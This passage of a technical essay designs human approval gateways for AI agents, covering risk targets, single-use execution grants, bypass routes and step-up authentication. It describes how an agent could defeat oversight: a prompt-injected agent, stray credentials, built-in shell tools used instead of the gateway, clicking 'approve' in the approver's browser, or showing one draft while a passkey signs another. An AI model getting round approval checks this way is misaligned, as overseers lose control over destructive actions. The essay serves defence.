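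The hourly measure also fits human error poorly. It suits a fault that persists until someone repairs it, such as a broken rule that forwards every deletion without review. The agent sends a harmful request about every 50 days, so if the operator found that fault within a week, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that a harmful request had already gone through. An approver's misjudgement affects a single decision and does damage immediately if the request is harmful. An operator can count both kinds of failure in harms per year, so the target is clearer as a tolerable frequency of harm and a maximum acceptable miss rate, stated alongside the SIL and its mode.

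### When nobody knows the harmful share

In a process plant, the frequency of an initiating event comes from operating experience or failure-rate handbooks. No such handbook exists for agents, so the figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption. The table varies it tenfold in each direction and keeps the tolerable rate at one harm in 100 years.

| Harmful share | Demands a year | Risk reduction factor | Highest acceptable PFD | Level from the PFD column | Level that applies |
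|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.73 | 73 | 0.0137 | SIL 1 | SIL 1 (low demand) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.3 | 730 | 0.00137 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 (high demand) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73 | 7,300 | 0.000137 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 (high demand) |

The applicable level is SIL 1 in every row, although the required miss rate ranges from one harmful request in 73 to one in 7,300. The level is therefore a poor summary of what the approver has to achieve. SIL 2 appears only in the middle row, in the column that does not apply to that row.

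The harmful share may also change from week to week. An attacker who finds that an agent follows instructions in invoices can send more invoices, whereas a valve does not fail more often because someone notices it is badly guarded. A target based on last year's average would then be too lenient when the gateway is busiest. The operator can allow for this by basing the target on a bad month, or by having the gateway stop the agent after several refusals in a short time.

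The SIL also depends on how the operator groups the harms, because each SIL belongs to one function that guards against one specific hazardous event. Suppose the 7.3 harmful requests a year divide evenly among ten kinds, such as deletions and payments, so that each kind produces 0.73 demands a year. If the operator tolerates each kind once in 100 years, each function needs only SIL 1, but some harm will occur every ten years. To keep the total at one in 100 years, the operator can tolerate each kind only once in 1,000 years. Each function then needs a PFD of 0.00137, which falls in the SIL 2 band because its demands come less than once a year. Grouping the harms this way changes the rating from SIL 1 to SIL 2, even though the approver faces the same requests and the same overall target as before.

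The operator can avoid much of this difficulty by reducing the number of demands. ISO/IEC describes an order of priority in which inherently safe design comes first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. A token that cannot delete volumes is inherently safe design, so it ranks above a gateway, which is a guard. The token protects equally well whether the agent tries to delete a volume once a year or once a day.

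### Adding layers that fail separately

An approver who may miss only one harmful request in 730 has a hard task, which automatic rules could make easier. If the rules block nine out of ten harmful requests before a person sees them, the approver meets 0.73 a year instead of 7.3 and may miss one in 73. This calculation is valid only if the two layers fail independently. Jahanian notes that LOPA requires layers to be independent both of each other and of the initiating event.

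Rules and approvers will often violate that condition, because requests that get past the rules tend to be hard for people to catch too. If 90 of 100 harmful requests are obvious and ten are subtle, an approver who misses only one subtle request has a miss rate of 1 per cent. If rules now block the 90 obvious requests, LOPA multiplies the rules' miss rate of 0.1 by the approver's 0.01 and predicts that one harmful request in 1,000 will get through. But the approver still misses one of the ten subtle requests, so one in 100 gets through, as before. The rules shorten the queue, which may help the approver concentrate, but they do not reduce the harm by themselves.

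The agent and the gateway can also fail together. Tantawy and colleagues study this in chemical plants, where the control system and the safety system usually exchange data over a network. An attacker can break into the safety system directly or can take over the control system and use the link between them. The safety system survives only if both routes fail, so the probability that it falls to an attack is:

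P(S) = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − c × k)

Here d is the chance of a direct break-in, c is the chance that the attacker takes over the control system, and k is the chance of getting from there into the safety system.

For a gateway, the agent takes the place of the control system. Suppose an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking into the gateway directly, and a 5 per cent chance of getting in through a compromised agent. If the harmful request comes from a prompt injection, the attacker already controls the agent, so c is 1 and P(S) is about 5.1 per cent. That is 37 times the acceptable miss rate, although the direct break-in risk alone would have met the target. The injected text might also mislead the approver without any break-in, if the agent repeats it when explaining the request.

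When layers depend on each other, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) presents a different calculation for AI agents. It simulates how a failure spreads through a system and divides the probability of catastrophe without a control by the probability with it, which gives a figure much like a risk reduction factor. It multiplies the figures for different controls only where their effects are roughly separable, and models overlapping controls jointly.

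Karim and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot, where the controls reduce the probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 77 per cent to 51 per cent, a factor of only 1.5. They use default values as inputs and advise readers to use the risk scores only for comparison. An operator could use the method to choose between two gateway designs, but not to show that either meets a target of 730.

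### Where the idea of a rated safeguard comes from

Rail-safety specialists Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that whether AI needs a SIL depends on what it controls. Engineers treat a control system as a black box when they decide its SIL, so the same analysis works for ordinary software and neural networks. A nursing robot that carries patients would surely need a SIL, while an assistance system normally would not if a human can always override it.

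An approval gateway relies on that exception by placing a human override in front of every dangerous action. The override works only if the human responds when needed. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes two fatal crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver, who was supposed to be monitoring it, did not react. Even if the agent needs no rating, the safeguard must provide all of the risk reduction, which is the argument for rating the gateway.

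ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, comes closest to describing this arrangement. One of the three uses it covers is a non-AI safety function that protects equipment under an AI system's control. It also classifies AI by use, which helps draw the boundary. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it, for example by raising or lowering the number of demands on it. An agent behind a gateway is at level C. A model that sorted requests inside the gateway, and so decided which ones a person saw, would be at level A, where the AI is part of the safety function. A model that only drafted the list of privileged endpoints during development would be at level B.

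The agent should arguably stay at level C, since Ladkin writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle black-box software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. He also criticises TR 5469 for treating an AI system as a model that answers queries, which does not fit some real controllers, such as the adaptive ones that NASA tested in aircraft. That criticism matters less for a gateway, which has to block a harmful request whatever kind of system produced it.

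Nobody can certify a gateway against TR 5469, because the report gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. In October 2024, Myklebust and colleagues presented TS 22440 as the next step towards a European standard that manufacturers could use to show compliance with EU law. An operator who wants to cite it should check ISO's catalogue to see which parts are in force.

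The proposal to rate an approval gateway at SIL 2 has no identifiable original publication, and no certified example appears to exist. The nearest published design is in ANNIE's *Functional-Safety Framing*, which describes a platform for running AI agents. The platform treats the language model as an unreliable channel and requires a separate program based on formal logic to sign the actions the model proposes. An approval gateway would give that role to a person. The design follows patterns from ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls that uses its own performance levels instead of SILs. ANNIE states that no outside body has assessed the platform and that ANNIE has published none of the failure figures certification would require.

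## Building a gateway that is the only route to the endpoint

The target of one missed harmful request in 730 applies to the gateway and the approver together, so a harmful request that bypasses the gateway counts as a miss. If one in 500 harmful requests did so, the operator would fail the target even with a perfect approver. The gateway therefore has to control every route to the endpoint and carry out exactly the action that the approver accepted.

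### One deletion from draft to log

Suppose an agent that maintains a staging environment asks to delete a storage volume called vol-17, which the operator's policy allows only with approval. The steps largely follow *OpenPort Protocol*. The agent sends the gateway the operation's name and arguments, with a credential that allows it only to make requests. The gateway checks the credential, the agent's network address and its request rate, and then whether the policy lets this agent request the deletion. A request that fails any of these checks never becomes a draft for approval, so a malfunctioning agent cannot fill the approver's queue with requests that the policy forbids.

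Next, the gateway replaces descriptions in the arguments with exact values. The draft has to contain the volume's identifier, because "the oldest test volume" could mean a different volume by the time somebody approves the request. The gateway then looks up what the deletion would affect and adds the result as a preview. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* warns against treating missing data as a confirmed negative, so if the gateway cannot reach the list of attached services, the preview should show "unknown" rather than "0".

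A simplified draft might look like this:

```json
{
  "draft_id": "drf_204",
  "requested_by": "agent-ops-3",
  "operation": "volume.delete",
  "arguments": {"volume_id": "vol-17"},
  "agent_reason": "Unused since the last release test",
  "preview": {
    "environment": "staging",
    "attached_services": 0,
    "backups_also_deleted": 2
  },
  "request_hash": "sha256:7c1e...",
  "state_hash": "sha256:e04b...",
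  "policy_version": 17,
  "created_at": "10:02",
  "expires_at": "11:02",
  "status": "draft"
}
```

The agent's reason has its own field so the approver can tell it apart from the facts the gateway looked up. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and any change to the data changes the hash. The request hash covers the operation, its arguments and the preview, and the state hash covers the volume's current condition.

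While the agent waits, it can use the draft's identifier to check the draft's status, and the software that runs the agent can save its progress and resume later. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for using agents with scientific control systems, saves progress this way and also lets operators edit a proposed action before they approve it. A gateway that allows edits should treat the edited version as a new draft, because the old preview no longer describes it.

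The approver uses a separate interface to accept the draft, and the gateway creates an approval record:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "apr_88",
  "draft_id": "drf_204",
  "decision": "approve",
  "approved_by": "m.okafor",
  "request_hash": "sha256:7c1e...",
  "state_hash": "sha256:e04b...",
  "policy_version": 17,
  "decided_at": "10:12",
  "expires_at": "10:17",
  "status": "issued"
}
```

Before acting, the gateway checks that the approval is unused and unexpired, and that the hashes and policy version still match. It then attaches its own credential, calls the endpoint and logs the result. *OpenPort Protocol* requires every execution record to refer to exactly one draft, so an investigator can trace a deletion back to the request and the person who approved it. The gateway also logs refusals and failures, but never credentials.

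An attacker who can edit the log can hide what happened. In aiAuthZ, Kodathala's rule-based gateway, each log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain. An attacker with full control of the log could still recalculate all the hashes. To detect this, the operator has to regularly copy the latest hash to storage that the gateway cannot alter.

### Closing the other routes

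Only the gateway should have a working credential for the privileged endpoint. Giving the gateway a token is not enough if other tokens remain in configuration files or deployment scripts, like the one the agent found at PocketOS. The operator should create a new credential for the gateway, revoke the others, and check the endpoint's own list of valid credentials. People will keep creating tokens, so somebody has to repeat the check while the gateway is in service.

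aiAuthZ includes a credential broker for this purpose. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after it has allowed the call. By default, however, aiAuthZ returns a verdict and leaves the agent's software to make the call. The operator has to switch on forwarding before the broker can keep the secret away from the agent. Without forwarding, the agent's software needs a credential of its own and could use it without asking the gateway.

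*Containing the Autonomous Operator* instead puts the credentials in separate tool servers behind the gateway, each with only the permissions that its own tools need. An attacker who breaks into one tool server therefore gains less than one who breaks into a gateway that holds every credential. The drawback is that each tool server must reject calls that did not come through the gateway.

A network block gives some protection even if a credential leaks. In the same Kubernetes design, the agent can connect only to the gateway, the language model's address and the DNS service. It has no route to the cluster's API, so a stolen token can't be used from the agent's machine. An operator can't redesign the network of an outside host such as Railway, but it can still restrict the agent's outgoing connections. Some services also let customers limit a credential to particular network addresses.

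Other programs can give the agent an indirect route to the endpoint. If the agent can edit configuration files and a deployment system applies every edit automatically, the agent can delete a service without contacting the gateway. The Kubernetes design only lets the agent propose such edits, and a person has to merge them. An agent that could merge its own proposals could bypass the approval.

Agents can also bypass the gateway through built-in tools. Kodathala found that agents used their own shell and file tools instead of the gateway. aiAuthZ includes a program that scans the configuration of common agent software and reports an error if these tools are still on. Kodathala advises running it automatically whenever the configuration changes, since a check done only at setup would miss later changes. A network block is stronger protection because the scan only reads configuration files.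 With the block in place, a shell tool that the scan missed can still run commands but cannot reach the endpoint.

The gateway also needs a separate host where the agent has no login, so that the agent cannot change the approval rules. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, keeps permission settings on the agent's own machine. Its agents can edit a user's project files freely, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change their own permission settings.

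Requesting and approving need separate credentials too, or the agent could approve its own drafts. The approver's credential must stay off the agent's machine. If the agent can control a browser in which the approver is logged in, it can click "approve" itself, which is one reason to ask the approver for fresh proof of identity. Separate credentials don't protect against a dishonest operator. Where that matters, someone other than the person who gave the agent its task should approve the result.

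### Tying an approval to one action

An approval should allow one specific action. Without this link, an agent could obtain approval to delete vol-17 and then delete vol-71. *OpenPort Protocol* calculates the request hash as:

h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

Here t is the tool, x is the set of arguments, and I(t, x) is the predicted impact. H is the hash function, and C writes all three in a standard form so that programs listing the same fields in different orders get the same result. The Kubernetes design hashes only the tool and its arguments. Including the impact has the advantage of recording what the approver saw as well as what the agent asked for.

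The hash matters most when several programs handle the request. If one gateway stores the draft and later executes that copy, the agent cannot swap the arguments. If the agent has to send the call again after approval, or a separate approval service passes the decision to the gateway, the hash shows that the approver and the gateway are dealing with the same request.

A matching hash does not stop an agent from reusing an approval. An agent with approval for a 500-dollar refund could pay it many times, and the hash would match every time. The gateway therefore has to mark each approval as used. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives approvals an expiry time but does not state whether each one works only once, so an operator who follows it should add a single-use rule.

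An agent may also repeat a payment request innocently, because the connection dropped before it learned that the payment had gone through. In *OpenPort Protocol*, the agent can attach a key to each intended action. When the gateway receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. This does not help if the agent generates a new key for the retry, because the approver then sees what looks like a separate payment.

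Single-use approvals can be impractical for a long series of similar actions. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that submits samples for an instrument to analyse. A person approves a campaign once, fixing its objective, method, candidate samples, injection volume and budget. The agent can then submit individual samples, but it cannot exceed the budget, choose a sample outside the approved set or approve a campaign itself. This works when the approver can judge the whole set at the start and would accept the worst result within its limits, so it would be a poor way to approve "up to 50 deletions".

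Expiry stops anyone from using an old approval in circumstances the approver never considered. In the example, the draft waits up to an hour for a decision, but the approval lasts only five minutes because the gateway should act on it almost immediately. OpenPort's draft statuses are "draft", "confirmed", "canceled" and "failed", with none for expiry, so an operator would have to add a time limit.

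The gateway should refuse a request if nobody answers in time, or if it cannot reach the services that hold its policy, its approval records or the information for the preview. Otherwise, an attacker could get a request through by breaking one of those services. The gateway should give the agent a clear reason for the refusal, so that the agent can retry after a short wait if it hit a rate limit but stops if a human refused. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* specifies that an agent must not get around a refusal by using another tool or another agent.

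### What can change before the gateway acts

A valid approval may still be out of date. Suppose the gateway prepares the preview for deleting vol-17 at 10:02, a colleague attaches the volume to a production service at 10:09, and the approver approves the deletion at 10:12. The operation and its arguments have not changed, so a check of those alone would let the deletion through.

The state hash covers this case. *OpenPort Protocol* defines it as w = H(C(W(t, x))), where W(t, x) is a small record of the resource's current state, such as a version number. The gateway recalculates the hash just before acting and refuses if it has changed. The agent must then request a new preview and a new approval. The gateway should compute the original hash when it prepares the preview, because a hash computed when the approver clicks "approve" would already reflect the colleague's change.

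The policy may also change. A security team might ban all deletions at 10:10 while it investigates a break-in. OpenPort saves the policy that applied when the agent made the draft and executes the approved draft under that policy. As described, this might allow a deletion that the new policy forbids.

In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule. The system issues an execution grant, which is permission for one exact action, once the policies allow that action and the required evidence, such as a human approval, is valid. A grant starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". It works only if the action, evidence, context and policy versions haven't changed since the system made the decision. Any change of policy version voids the grant, even if the new policy would still allow the action.

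Strict matching can cause needless refusals. In one worked example, an agent transfers 7,500 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the context includes the account's balance and the version of its ledger. On a busy account, any other payment would change the ledger and void the grant. An operator can avoid many of these refusals by checking only what would affect the approver's decision, such as whether the balance still covers the payment.

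Even a check just before the action leaves a small gap. The colleague could attach vol-17 after the gateway checks it but before the gateway deletes it. Wu and colleagues therefore require the system to check the conditions, use up the grant and carry out the action as one indivisible step. This is possible when all three happen in one database. It is harder when the endpoint belongs to another company, unless the endpoint accepts conditional requests such as "delete vol-17 only if it is still at version 42". Otherwise, the gateway can make the gap very short but cannot remove it.

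The gateway may also crash halfway through a request. If it calls the endpoint before marking the grant as used, it may repeat the action after restarting. If it marks the grant first, it may restart with no record of whether the action happened. Marking the grant first is safer for payments and deletions, but somebody then has to check whether the action happened. Du and colleagues similarly note that a missing reply from a scientific instrument does not prove that it never accepted the command, so the software should check before sending it again.

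Wu and colleagues tested their grants with a small program. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant produced exactly one test action. In another 100 trials, attempts to use and revoke a grant coincided, and every trial ended in a valid state. The program kept its grants in a single process's memory, so these results support the design's logic but do not show that it works across several servers or with an outside endpoint.

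Revoking a grant helps only if the gateway has not used it yet. In the laboratory system, the "Stop" control cancels what the agent is doing but does not interrupt an injection the instrument has already started. An operator who presses such a button needs to know which actions are still running.

### How the published designs compare

The designs cover different parts of the problem. EPICS, in the fourth row, is control software for scientific instruments.

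| Design | What it enforces | Published tests | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenPort Protocol* | Drafts by default, approval through a separate interface, optional checks of impact and state | 20 unit tests and a basic conformance test | Durable storage, secure login for approvers, blocking other routes |
| aiAuthZ, by Kodathala | Rules on users, tools and arguments, with no human approval step | 58 unit tests, attack scenarios and trials on a running gateway | Switching off overlapping tools, restricting the network, sharing replay records |
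| *Containing the Autonomous Operator* | No direct route to the cluster, approvals tied to one call, a second check at the cluster's API | None; it works through four attacks on paper | Measuring performance and keeping several sets of rules consistent |
| EPICS gateway, by Du and colleagues | Read-only access except on named channels, with logging and rate limits | The authors present it as a recommendation | Human confirmation, and locks against simultaneous commands |
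| Execution grants, by Wu and colleagues | One exact action, used once, under unchanged conditions | 34 fixed cases, 15 further checks and 200 trials of simultaneous requests | Making sure that every route to the endpoint requires a grant |

OpenPort describes the approval process in the most detail, but its tests omit some of the parts most important here. At version 0.1.0, the project had no dedicated tests for the state check or for repeated requests with the same key, and it had not yet tested whether the log was complete. Its sample program keeps drafts and logs in memory by default, so a restart could lose both. The program also uses a deliberately minimal administrator login, which the protocol's text warns against using in production.

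aiAuthZ has the most extensive tests, although they concern automatic rules rather than human approval. In one trial, a language model connected to a running gateway tried to run a shell command, read secrets, send data to an outside address and delete the log. The gateway blocked all four attempts. Kodathala also installed the gateway on a separate virtual machine alongside OpenClaw, the agent software that Summer Yue used, and it refused a shell command from a user who was not the owner. Kodathala did not run the full destructive attack on an unprotected machine because it could have done real damage.

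Several copies of a gateway can undermine its protection if they do not share records. aiAuthZ gives each user's message a single-use number so that an attacker cannot resend a captured message. By default in a small installation, each gateway process keeps its own list of used numbers, so an attacker could get a captured message accepted by sending it to a process that has not seen it. Kodathala warns that the operator must provide one shared store. Approval records and rate limits have the same weakness. OpenPort's sample program allows 240 requests a minute for each key and network address, but three unconnected copies would allow up to 720.

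The Kubernetes design adds a useful second barrier. The cluster's API has its own rules against agents deleting services or reducing them to zero copies, and these apply even if somebody misconfigures the gateway. However, the sample rules apply only to accounts in the agents' section of the cluster, and the tool servers that make the changes have accounts in a different section. According to the accompanying description, the rules should cover those accounts too, but an operator who copied the sample unchanged would have no second barrier for calls from the tool servers.

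The EPICS gateway would control which instrument settings an agent can change, but human confirmation would happen in the agent's own software. If that software skipped the confirmation, the gateway would still forward a change to any permitted setting. Du and colleagues rely on further protection in the control system, including limits on speed and movement. They also recommend a lock that lets only one program command an instrument at a time. The lock should be as close as possible to the equipment, because a lock in the agent's software cannot stop a scientist's script from sending a conflicting command.

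An operator could combine OpenPort's drafts, execution grants for the final step, and the network restrictions and second barrier from the Kubernetes design. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole combination.

### When the gateway fails or a refusal does harm

A gateway that is the only route to the endpoint is also a single point of failure. If it works 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for nearly nine hours a year. An agent that makes 200 privileged requests a day would have about 73 of them fail during those hours.

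The alternative, forwarding requests without approval during outages, would let through an average of 0.0073 of the agent's 7.3 harmful requests a year. That is nearly three-quarters of the tolerable rate of 0.01 harms a year. The approver could then miss only about one harmful request in 2,700 while the gateway was running, instead of one in 730. This estimate assumes that outages happen at random, but an attacker who could crash the gateway would choose when to do it.

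Running several copies of the gateway reduces downtime, as long as they share a store of approvals and used grants. If a copy loses contact with the store, it should stop forwarding requests, since another copy may already have used the same approval. The operator has to make the store reliable too, or it becomes a single point of failure.

Refusing a request can do harm during an incident. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a checkout service that starts producing errors. The agent proposes a restart, and the gateway holds the request until the on-call engineer approves it. If the engineer is asleep, the request expires and customers still cannot pay. The paper acknowledges that approval slows repairs.

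If the operator allows some emergency actions in advance, each permission needs a limit, because an attacker can misuse protective actions too. The gateway might let an agent restart the checkout service once an hour, or add up to four servers, without approval. An agent that can revoke any key without approval could lock out the engineers who are trying to stop it. Letting it revoke only its own keys would be much less risky.

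If the gateway refuses a command to physical equipment, a heater might stay on or a sample might remain exposed to a beam. The machine-protection systems and the operator's override therefore have to work without the gateway.

### Emergency access for people

People need a way to reach the endpoint when the gateway is down, which engineers often call "break-glass" access. OpenPort and the Kubernetes design both include an emergency switch that disables the agent, but neither describes how a person would work on the endpoint without the gateway, so operators have to design that part themselves.

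The usual approach to emergency access is a separate credential in a secure store that does not depend on the gateway. If the gateway and the store use the same login service, one fault can disable both. The credential should allow only what an emergency is likely to require, and it should expire within about an hour. Retrieving the credential should immediately alert other people and create a log entry that the person using it cannot change.

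Requiring a second person to release the credential gives better protection against misuse, but nobody else may be available at three in the morning. A small team could let one engineer release it and have a colleague review every action the next day. For an endpoint that can move large sums or destroy the only copy of some data, requiring a second person will often be worth the delay.

The agent must never have this access. Before using the credential, the engineer should disable the agent by revoking its identity and ending its sessions with the gateway. The engineer should also work on a machine where no agent is running, because someone under pressure might paste the credential into a terminal or file that a coding agent can read. That would expose a stray token like the one that made the PocketOS deletion possible.

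After the emergency, the operator should replace the credential, compare the endpoint's own records with the engineer's account, and restart the agent only when the gateway is working again. Drafts from before the outage should expire, because their previews may no longer be accurate. The team should also practise the procedure so that they can discover a broken credential before an emergency.

If engineers take out the emergency credential every week because normal approval is too slow, it has become a second route to the endpoint. The operator then needs to make approval faster or move some actions to a lower tier.

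## Confirming who approved with step-up authentication

The approval record for deleting vol-17 names M. Okafor as the approver, and the gateway needs evidence that Okafor gave that approval. Suppose Okafor logs in to the approval page at 08:30, and at 14:12 the gateway receives an acceptance with the same session cookie, the secret value that keeps a user logged in. The cookie doesn't show who sent the acceptance. It could have come from Okafor, a colleague at the unlocked laptop, a thief with a copy of the cookie, or an agent that controls the browser.

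Forged approvals count toward the target of one missed harmful request in 730. If forgeries let through one harmful request in 1,460, they use half of that allowance, and the approver can misjudge only about one in 1,460. An attacker who plants a harmful request through prompt injection also has the strongest reason to forge its approval, so most forged approvals would be for harmful requests.

When an agent acts for a user, an old login is weaker evidence that the user is present than it is on an ordinary website. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an article from a company that sells login software, distinguishes permission from presence. Permission granted in the morning still holds in the afternoon, but the morning's login becomes weaker evidence of the user's presence with each passing hour. An agent may work unattended for days, or pause overnight and resume under the previous day's login.

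### Agent, approver and action

The gateway has to make three separate checks:

| Check | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticating the agent | Which agent sent the request? | The agent's own credential |
| Authenticating the approver | Who is accepting it, and are they present now? | A fresh login, or a signature from the approver's device |
| Authorizing the action | May this agent carry out this deletion? | The policy and an approval of this exact request |

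Passing one check does not mean the others have passed. The agent's credential is not evidence that Okafor is at the keyboard. A fingerprint match, however reliable, does not authorize a deletion that the policy forbids or that only a database administrator may approve.

The names of the standards make the second and third checks easy to confuse. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) has a "Step-Up Authorization Flow", which deals only with permissions. When an agent's token lacks a permission, such as "files:write", the server replies with the error "insufficient_scope". The agent's software then requests a new token covering both the missing permission and those it had already requested. The exchange does not establish how recently a person logged in.

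Using this flow to check whether a person is present would make matters worse. WorkOS points out that an agent that responds to a stale login by requesting wider permissions gains more access when there may be nobody watching.

### A fresh login, message by message

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines a standard way to demand a fresh login. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9470. It extends OAuth, a common system in which a login service gives a program an access token to present with each request. For an approval gateway, that program should be the approval page in Okafor's browser.

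The exchange starts when Okafor clicks "approve" and the page sends the acceptance with the token from 08:30. The gateway finds that login too old and replies:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
  error_description="Approval needs a recent login with a hardware key",
  acr_values="hardware-key",
  max_age="60"
```

The error code means that the token may be valid but the login behind it does not meet the gateway's requirements. The "acr_values" parameter lists acceptable kinds of login in order of preference, and "max_age" sets the maximum number of seconds allowed since the user last responded to a login prompt. "Hardware-key" is an invented label. The standard sets no universal ranking of login methods, so the gateway and the login service have to agree beforehand on what each label means.

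The page then sends Okafor's browser to the login service with the same two parameters. The service prompts Okafor to log in with a hardware key and issues a new token, which includes the kind of login ("acr") and when it took place ("auth_time"). If the service cannot carry out the required kind of login, it should return an error. If it issued a weaker token instead, the gateway would repeat the same challenge, and the page could get stuck in a loop.

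Finally, the page resends the original request with the new token, and the gateway checks both values before it records the approval. The gateway must compare "auth_time" with the clock, because an unexpired token can come from an old login. In an example token in the standard, the user logged in two seconds before the service issued the token, which is valid for about 47 minutes. With a "max_age" of 60, the gateway would stop accepting that token for approvals 60 seconds after the login. Renewing the token would not help, because renewal leaves "auth_time" unchanged.

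The agent should never receive the new token. If the agent's software ran this exchange, it would get proof that Okafor had just logged in and could use that proof for other requests until the minute was up. A compromised approval page could do the same. An operator who wants a separate login for each action therefore needs a rule that RFC 9470 does not contain, such as refusing a second approval that relies on the same login.

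Bertocci and Campbell warn that demanding stronger logins from only some users may show an attacker which users have the most privileges, and so whom to target with fake login pages. They also warn that a malicious server could trigger login prompts at will. The gateway can limit the first risk by checking that the existing token is valid before it replies with its login requirements.

### Asking on another device

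RFC 9470 sends the approver through a browser, which is unsafe if an agent controls that browser. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative, CIBA, in which the login service contacts the approver on a separate device, often a phone. The request can start on a device the approver doesn't control, such as a bank teller's computer, a petrol pump or, in this case, the gateway.

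CIBA is a specification from the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards. Some vendors' pages mislabel it as RFC 9126, which is Pushed Authorization Requests, a standard in which a program sends its request details directly to the login service before redirecting the user's browser there.

The gateway begins with a direct message to the login service. Without the gateway's own credential, it might look like this:

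```http
POST /bc-authorize HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

scope=openid&login_hint=m.okafor&binding_message=W4SCT
&acr_values=hardware-key&requested_expiry=300
```

The "login_hint" identifies the approver, and "requested_expiry" is the requested time limit in seconds. The service immediately returns an identifier called "auth_req_id", the actual time limit and, usually, the minimum time the gateway must wait between checks for the result. It then contacts Okafor's phone, where Okafor logs in and accepts or refuses.

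Meanwhile, the gateway checks for the result every five seconds, unless the service specifies a different interval. The service returns "authorization_pending" while it waits for Okafor's answer, "access_denied" if Okafor refuses, and "expired_token" if time runs out. If Okafor accepts, the service issues its tokens to the gateway, and the identifier stops working.

The gateway can also register to be notified when the result is ready ("ping") or to receive the tokens directly from the service ("push"). With push, the gateway must also check that nobody has altered the delivery. Polling and ping are simpler to secure because the gateway identifies itself when it collects the result.

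The example in the CIBA specification gives the user two minutes, but the draft for vol-17 waits up to an hour. If the gateway started CIBA as soon as the agent made its request, the prompt could expire while Okafor was in a meeting. The gateway can send an ordinary notification first and start CIBA only after Okafor has read the draft and chosen to accept it.

The "binding_message" is a short code that appears on both screens so Okafor can tell that the prompt on the phone belongs to the draft on the laptop. It is optional and does not describe the action. An agent controlling the laptop could show the code for its own request beside a harmless draft, and the codes would match.

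An attacker who knows Okafor's username might also flood the phone with prompts. To defend against this, Fernandez and colleagues include an optional "user code", a secret the user must supply before the service sends a prompt. The code gives little protection if Okafor types it on a computer the agent can read. The gateway can protect Okafor better by accepting approval attempts only for existing drafts and limiting how many prompts each agent can cause.

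### Tying the approval to what the approver saw

Neither a recent login nor a matching code establishes what Okafor agreed to. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a way to put the action itself into the request, published as RFC 9396. OAuth permissions are normally broad labels such as "purchase". The new parameter, "authorization_details", can describe one transfer of 123.50 euros to Merchant A. A deletion might look like this:

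```json
[{
  "type": "volume_deletion",
  "actions": ["delete"],
  "identifier": "vol-17",
  "environment": "staging",
  "backups_also_deleted": 2
}]
```

The operator defines the "volume_deletion" type, and the login service must reject unknown types and fields. The service shows the details to the approver, then makes the approved version available to the gateway, for example inside the token. That version may differ from the request, because the standard lets a user grant less than a program requested and lets the service add information. The standard also provides no general method for comparing two sets of details. For a deletion or payment, the gateway should require the approved version to match the draft exactly.

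If the details travel through a browser, somebody could change them on the way. The gateway can prevent this by signing them or by sending them directly to the login service, as RFC 9126 specifies. It can also put them in a CIBA request, which doesn't pass through the browser. Okafor's phone could then show "delete vol-17 and two backups" as well as "W4SCT", if the login service's app supports it.

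With RFC 9396, the gateway still relies on the login service to report that Okafor approved the details. A passkey, which is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password, can provide evidence from Okafor's own device. The website sends a "challenge", normally a random value, and the device signs it with the private key after a fingerprint, face or PIN check. The website then verifies the signature with the public key. A browser will use a passkey only on the site it was created for, so a fake login page cannot collect a usable signature.

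The gateway can tie the signature to one action by calculating the challenge from the draft's request hash and a fresh random number. A signature for deleting vol-17 then fails for vol-71, and nobody can reuse it later. But Okafor can't tell which volume a hash refers to by looking at it. If an agent controls the laptop, it can display the deletion of vol-17 while giving the passkey the challenge for vol-71, and Okafor will produce a valid signature for the wrong deletion.

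European payment law addresses the same problem through "dynamic linking". For most remote electronic payments, the European Commission's 2018 technical standards require the bank to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. The bank must also protect the information it displays, because a payer who sees a false amount could approve the wrong payment.

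An approval gateway needs the same links, but a payment is easier to describe. A payer knows most of what matters from the amount and payee, but an approver can't tell from "delete vol-17" whether customers depend on the volume. The request hash therefore includes the preview. The payment rules legally bind payment providers, while RFC 9396 only defines a format that operators may choose to use.

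### A device outside the agent's control

All these methods depend on at least one screen and one input that the agent has not taken over. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), short for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", makes this a formal requirement. In such a protocol, the service accepts every approval that an honest person gives and never accepts an approval of a message that the person was not shown or did not approve. It must reject these false approvals even if the agent fully controls the person's computer.

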